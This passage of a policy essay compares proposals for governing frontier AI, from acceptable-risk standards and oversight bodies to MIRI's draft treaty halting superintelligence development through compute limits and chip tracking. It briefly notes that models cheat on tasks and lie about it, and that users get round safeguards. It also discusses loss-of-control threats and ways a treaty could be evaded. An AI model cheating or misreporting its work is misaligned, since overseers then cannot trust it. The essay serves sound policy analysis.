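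Pistillo cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and that they probably wouldn't pause if they couldn't produce them. In response, Pistillo proposes phasing in the commitment to act on safety cases more slowly than the commitment to write them. This is realistic, but it delays the commitment that would constrain a company most.

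### Principles, rules and the baseline for risk

A drafter also has to decide how specific each requirement should be. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to follow a particular test protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because an official has to judge each case.

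They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are immature, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. It also depends on close oversight, because a legislature that adopted the principles without funding enforcement would end up with something close to a voluntary policy.

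The two approaches can go in the same standard. In the cyber example, a regulator could set the tolerance as a firm number, while the company chose its own filters and security measures and defended them to an assessor. Pistillo quotes a useful test for any threshold from British government guidance: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed it. A drafter can try this before publication by giving a few colleagues the threshold's wording and a set of invented test results, then comparing their answers.

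The standard must also specify the baseline for measuring risk. The 10 points in the example are the difference between criminals who have the model and criminals who have no AI help. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals 8 of those points, a relative standard would count only the remaining 2, and the company could let half of the groups have its model's full help. An absolute standard that keeps the baseline at no AI help would still allow only a tenth.

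The fixed baseline prevents companies from loosening their safeguards one after another, but it can make a careful company keep safeguards that do little good because criminals can use a rival's model instead. This problem mostly disappears if the standard also binds the rival. It remains if the rival has already published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. The best compromise is probably a fixed baseline that only the regulator can change, with a public explanation each time.

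### A standards body or a federal agency

Governments, private firms and industry bodies can all check whether a company meets a standard. In 2026, two chief executives proposed different bodies for this role. In June, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules alone were no longer enough and that a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight.

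The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* details the legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay, and The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* details Hassabis's plan.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A private body under federal oversight, with a mostly independent board | The government |
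| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Public bodies or approved private evaluators |
| Which models | Any that reach set scores on benchmarks | Those above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and evasion of safeguards | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds these up |
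| Power over a release | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Can block a release or reverse it |

Hassabis wanted developers to submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would initially update its tests every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Choosing models by benchmark score works even when better algorithms make a compute threshold obsolete, although a developer could try to keep its scores just below the cutoff. Anthropic's spending test fills a gap in the state laws, which exempt a rich laboratory with no product to sell from most duties.

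Both plans leave out the first step of Campos and colleagues' method, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Amodei asks for "high standards of safety" and Hassabis for a protocol that models must pass, but neither specifies how much risk a passing model may pose.

The dispute over who should hold the power to block is sharper because the US government had already used it. TechCentral reports that in June the commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls within days of their launch, after Amazon researchers got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later. The company said less capable rival models could do the same things and that the negotiation had followed no rules or protocol.

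This episode supports having a written procedure, which either plan would provide. It also shows the danger of giving more power to officials who may use it arbitrarily. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), Amodei's answer is to limit the blocking power to four kinds of risk and add guarantees against political favouritism. Neither plan would by itself remove the government's export-control powers, so an administration could still bypass the procedure.

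Licensed private evaluators could suit both plans. They can hire specialists more easily than a government can, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work. But evaluators that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should probably choose the evaluator for each model.

### What has come of the two plans

Hassabis's plan had the better start. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported it within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point for discussion. Less than a week later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

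The administration chose the voluntary White House accord instead. Under it, each company sets up internal controls and a team to check them, appoints an outside auditor and forms a committee of independent board members. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, which Amodei's agency would need. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

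Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The accord includes the outside check found in both plans, but not Hassabis's common tests or Amodei's power to block.

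It also lacks rules for the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that without such rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. He has a business interest in this, but he is probably right, since a company that only has to show it hired an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one. A technical governance team could help without waiting for Congress, by drafting minimum tests and setting out the level of evidence an auditor should require.

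### Measurement, cost and capture

Critics of a standard based on acceptable risk can say that the numbers are mostly guesses. Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is still difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risk. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the number of groups, the help they get and the share of costly break-ins are each three times higher than the company estimated, the true risk is 27 times higher, and a company that thinks it is at the 1% limit is causing about one disaster every four years.

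Supporters reply that a company already accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, and that writing that level down lets others object to it. A standard can also require the company to use the pessimistic end of each estimate, or follow GovAI's advice to NIST and keep risk estimates out of individual release decisions. These replies are fairly convincing for misuse, where police and security firms have records of past attacks. They are much weaker for loss of control, where there are few comparable events to count and a precise figure would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever supplied it.

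Cost is less of a problem for the analysis, because much of it can be done early. Campos and colleagues point out that a company can set its tolerance, model the risks, pair the thresholds and forecast which ones the model is likely to cross, all before the final training run. Only the measurements and the open-ended red-teaming have to wait for the model itself. Working early also leaves fewer decisions for the last weeks before a release, when commercial pressure is greatest. But preparation can't remove the cost of having to stop when the safeguards fall short, and companies will resist that requirement most.

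One of the two worries about "capture" is that large companies will use safety rules to keep out small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that build an anti-competitive "moat". Hassabis exempts start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* says this avoids the accusation. That is true for most small companies, but not for a start-up whose first model reaches the frontier.

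The other worry is that the companies will control the body that examines them. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". He also pointed out that comparable bodies in international finance worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced penalties. Hassabis's mostly independent board partly addresses the worry about control. His plan to make the tests compulsory would create a penalty, but only for companies that want to sell in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that foreign developers would have any other reason to submit their models.

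Government agencies can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A drafter can reduce the danger in either kind of body by having companies fund it through a levy they can't withhold after a bad result, barring its examiners from working for those companies for a year or two after they leave, and requiring it to publish its reasons whenever it approves a model.

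## Drafting rules to limit or halt AI development

A standard based on acceptable risk lets a company continue development once it has shown that its system is safe enough. MIRI's Technical Governance Team thinks nobody can currently show this for artificial superintelligence, so it drafts rules for halting development instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with reasons and historical precedents.

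Scher and colleagues begin their case for a halt with how companies make models. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Companies still can't reliably stop users from getting round models' restrictions, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. Scher and colleagues infer that companies are not on track to solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence before they build it. Some difficulties may appear only in a system so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake. They also argue that a licensing agency or standards body wouldn't help, because its officials wouldn't know how to align such a system either.

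According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The treaty is based on a weaker claim, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at everything, so most respondents gave a lower figure. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require that the risk be large compared with the downsides of a halt and that a halt would reduce it.

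Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Waiting also makes control harder, because chips keep spreading and, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it as well as those that could train it. One country can't do this alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

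### The limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could admit others later. A technical body would organise inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. The limits themselves are in FLOP:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, use only listed techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
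| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The top limit is one hundredth of the thresholds in the American state laws, and a training run of that size costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that much computation. People could keep using the 50 to 100 existing models above the limit, partly because many of their weights are already public. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

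MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training computation. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but a developer learns a model's abilities only after training it. The developer can estimate the computation beforehand, and inspectors can check it. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It admits that even a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

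### Finding the chips

Governments would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

The team's timetable starts with the largest clusters. The running times are based on the assumption that the chips work at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

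| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most sizes, the authorities would find a cluster shortly before it could finish a prohibited run. The largest clusters are an exception, but they are very hard to hide. The timetable works less well for sizes between its rows. A cluster of 90 H100s could stay unregistered until the second year, yet would need only 130 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators would also have to resolve a conflict between the timetable and the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit.

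New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The coalition would track each new chip from the factory to a registered facility and would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power readings and repeat runs of the work the owner declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs far more communication between chips than inference (running a finished model). If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

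### Research, inspections and force

Limits on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less of it. The treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

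Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential. They compare the restrictions to a 1946 American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to agree unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. They rely instead on each power's own intelligence services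 and on whistleblowers, to whom their treaty offers asylum.

A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If a country broke the rules, the other members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the treaty allows sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The team cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of such strikes is believable against a country without nuclear weapons, but much less so between the United States and China, which would each have to comply mainly out of fear of superintelligence itself.

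### What governments would have to build first

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for stopping or restricting AI. All of them need substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing. Most also need strong security for model weights and restrictions on publishing them. Most rely on at least some technology that is far from ready, so governments couldn't put those plans fully into effect as soon as they agreed to them.

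Chip tracking is the most urgent item, since many of the plans depend on it and delay makes it harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also want governments to fund tamper-resistant chips that can report how their owners use them, set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and avoid building secret data centres. Secure chips might take two to five years to develop, so for the first few years inspectors would have to work on site.

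### How long the thresholds would last

The main technical weakness of a compute threshold, which MIRI raised with the senators in 2024, is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes 12 × log 10 ÷ log r months. The table shows how long it would take for a system that needs 10^25 FLOP today to fit under the treaty's 10^24 limit, and how soon a single H100 could do what 16 do now.

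| Yearly reduction | Basis | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | One H100 matches today's 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 25 months | 30 months |
| 6 times | Middle value, for illustration | 15 months | 19 months |
| 16 times | Low end of MIRI's estimate | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's estimate | 7 months | 8 months |

Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the long first stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages, which companies have greatly improved. Its estimate comes from a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

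Other estimates are mostly nearer the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thought MIRI's figures were too high. Companies may have trained newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rate of several times a year, possibly ten or more, but changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms.

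For this treaty, the higher figures are probably the safer guide, because a developer under the limit would use every stage of training. But they measure how few resources a company needs to match an ability someone has already reached, and don't show that a new ability would appear first in a small model.

MIRI expected its draft treaty to take effect one to two years after publication. If the efficiency of training methods grew by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the original methods. If it grew by a factor of 16 each year, the same run would match one of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model.

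One of the team's two answers is to set the limits low and lower them further if necessary. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But if the training limit falls tenfold, the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered must also shrink tenfold to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible and think would be wrong to attempt.

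The other answer is to slow the decline itself by limiting research, and the treaty depends heavily on this. Even a partly effective ban would help. If it cut the yearly reduction in the computation needed from 16-fold to twofold, a tenfold fall would take 40 months instead of 10. However, the team wants a halt that could last for decades, and at that rate the computation needed would fall a millionfold in 20 years. A partly effective ban might therefore give governments several more years, but a halt of decades would need a nearly complete one. A single discovery could also shorten the time abruptly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

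### Computation spent after training

A developer can also get better results from a small model by letting it reason longer before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine rules based on training computation. During a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026).

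Ruiloba Portilla found that extra reasoning can replace some training, but with diminishing returns. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to match the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although he gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. Scores eventually stopped rising however long the models reasoned, so a limit on training still limits ability to some extent, at least on tests like these. He warns that his data are limited and weighted towards science and tasks that a computer can mark.

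He was more worried about Ord's second argument, that a model could reason at length to produce excellent training material for its successor, which would then do the same for the next. On his main estimate, the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell by a factor of about 73 a year, so such material is getting much cheaper. It is impossible to tell from the public data whether companies already do this. The treaty counts self-play as training, but its definition seems to leave out the computation one model uses to write training material for another, which a drafter could add.

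The permission to keep using existing models is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues included it because they judged in August 2025 that running those models didn't obviously do much to speed up AI research. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate such research, the rules would have to cover inference too, which is much harder to monitor. In late 2026, METR estimated from inside Anthropic that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that models may already have reached that point. A new draft would probably need rules about what existing models may do, and those rules would have to distinguish a model designing a better training method from one fixing a customer's website.

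### Cheating in secret

Sceptics expect signatories to cheat. The team's reply is fairly convincing for large projects. A site with 10,000 H100s needs 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can often spot its substation and waste heat. Construction workers, engineers and researchers would also know about it. But 100 H100s draw only 70 kilowatts, less than a typical supermarket, so satellites are of little use for finding small sites.

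Someone could try to evade the treaty by splitting the work across many small sites, such as 50 buildings with 15 H100s each, just under the limit for registration. The 750 chips would cost about $23 million at 2025 prices. They could perform 10^24 FLOP in 16 days if the distance between buildings didn't slow them down, or in about a month if it halved their efficiency. The treaty would still prohibit this, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

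Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could allow training at the scale of the largest models without a large data centre, and he wants rules that specifically detect and prevent it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from training on computers contributed by volunteers. The difference matters for enforcement because buying 750 chips leaves sales records, while volunteers may already own the hardware they need. The treaty limits the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, partly to make distributed training harder.

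Inside registered facilities, a cap on the connections between chips looks more promising. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) were fairly confident in their conclusions about such caps, but less so in the details. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that any one of several measures for data centres would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Governments might need a year to install these measures, and developers might need at least another year to work around them, unless AI was speeding up the research. That exception matters a good deal if governments agree to a halt only after AI has begun to speed up research.

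*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. If so, the treaty would work for as long as dangerous training runs stayed above that size. Nobody knows that size, which probably depends on how much intrusion people will accept.

### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues expect few countries to refuse to join and continue developing AI alone once the United States and China agree, because only members could buy chips, which they would use under supervision. Countries that still refused would face sanctions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, possibly force. MIRI's Abecassis compares the arrangement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

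The analogy holds only if both powers see the threat. In 2025 the team wrote that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. If only one joined, the agreement would leave out the country most able to keep developing AI. If both joined, a smaller country would have trouble making or buying enough chips, at least until better methods reduced the number it needed.

### Secrets and power

Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things they shouldn't. The treaty lets them examine code and data on site but not take storage devices away, and sensitive facilities could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work suggests testing models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. One of the team's 2026 projects studied such environments, and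 another surveyed defences against side channels, which are clues such as power use that reveal what a computer is processing.

These methods may help the two leading powers more than anyone else. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from inspectors from both countries, who would check its training code. Either country could refuse, and the company might suspect it of having commercial motives.

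The two powers could also amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, while other members could only make recommendations. Critics worry that this would concentrate power, and that governments could use the tracking of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could end up with unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

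Their reply is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away, or impossible, would compare the treaty with ordinary life and see only the new surveillance. The treaty could reduce the problem by giving other countries seats on the Executive Council from the start and an independent court of appeal, though both would slow decisions that the team wants made within days.

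### What opponents would do instead

Some opponents think a halt is unwarranted because the benefits of AI are large and the danger is manageable. They want to build defences early, for instance by using AI to fix software before attackers can exploit it. Scher and colleagues support such work but doubt that it is enough. Attack may take fewer resources than defence, as is perhaps true of biological weapons, and attackers may get useful systems before the defences are finished.

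Others accept that alignment is unsolved but expect AI to help solve it. OpenAI once had a group working on this, and it is a main aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers. On this view, a short pause at the right moment might be enough. The team replies that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that any system clever enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. People would then have to check research they couldn't have done themselves. Neither side has good evidence about how well this would go, so they disagree largely about how much risk to take while finding out.

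Other plans would put governments in charge of AI development without halting it. One is a single international project, which would remove the race between countries. In another, one country would stay ahead while slowing its rivals, for example with export controls. The team objects that under both plans somebody still builds a system that nobody knows how to align.

A milder criticism is that the limit is too low. Companies have already trained models with well over 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so a treaty could allow somewhat smaller runs and let people keep larger clusters at home and at work. But as training methods improve, developers could build more capable models within the same limit. Even if training efficiency improves threefold each year, setting the limit 100 times higher would shorten the protection it gives by about four years.

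Many people think a halt is unattainable. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet, and the American government has resisted much weaker laws at home. They sketch a possible route in six stages, beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration, a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and limited sharing of information about chips. Later the two countries would warn each other of large training runs and test their inspection methods together. The full treaty would come only in the fourth stage. This is more realistic than starting with a ban, but with every year spent on the early stages, the final treaty would have to control smaller amounts of computation.

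The treaty's terms for lifting the limits are less developed than its terms for imposing them. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious project under global monitoring, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as success. To end the halt, governments would need a safety standard for superintelligence, which the team says nobody can meet today. Work on such standards would therefore be useful even to people who want to halt development first.

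*AI governance to avoid extinction*, the team's research agenda, distinguishes an "Off Switch", the ability to stop AI development, from a "Halt", the decision to stop it. A government that isn't convinced of the danger could still track chips and develop inspection methods as insurance, and it would need much of the same equipment to enforce export controls. Opponents of a halt may resist these preparations too, because they would make a halt easier to carry out.
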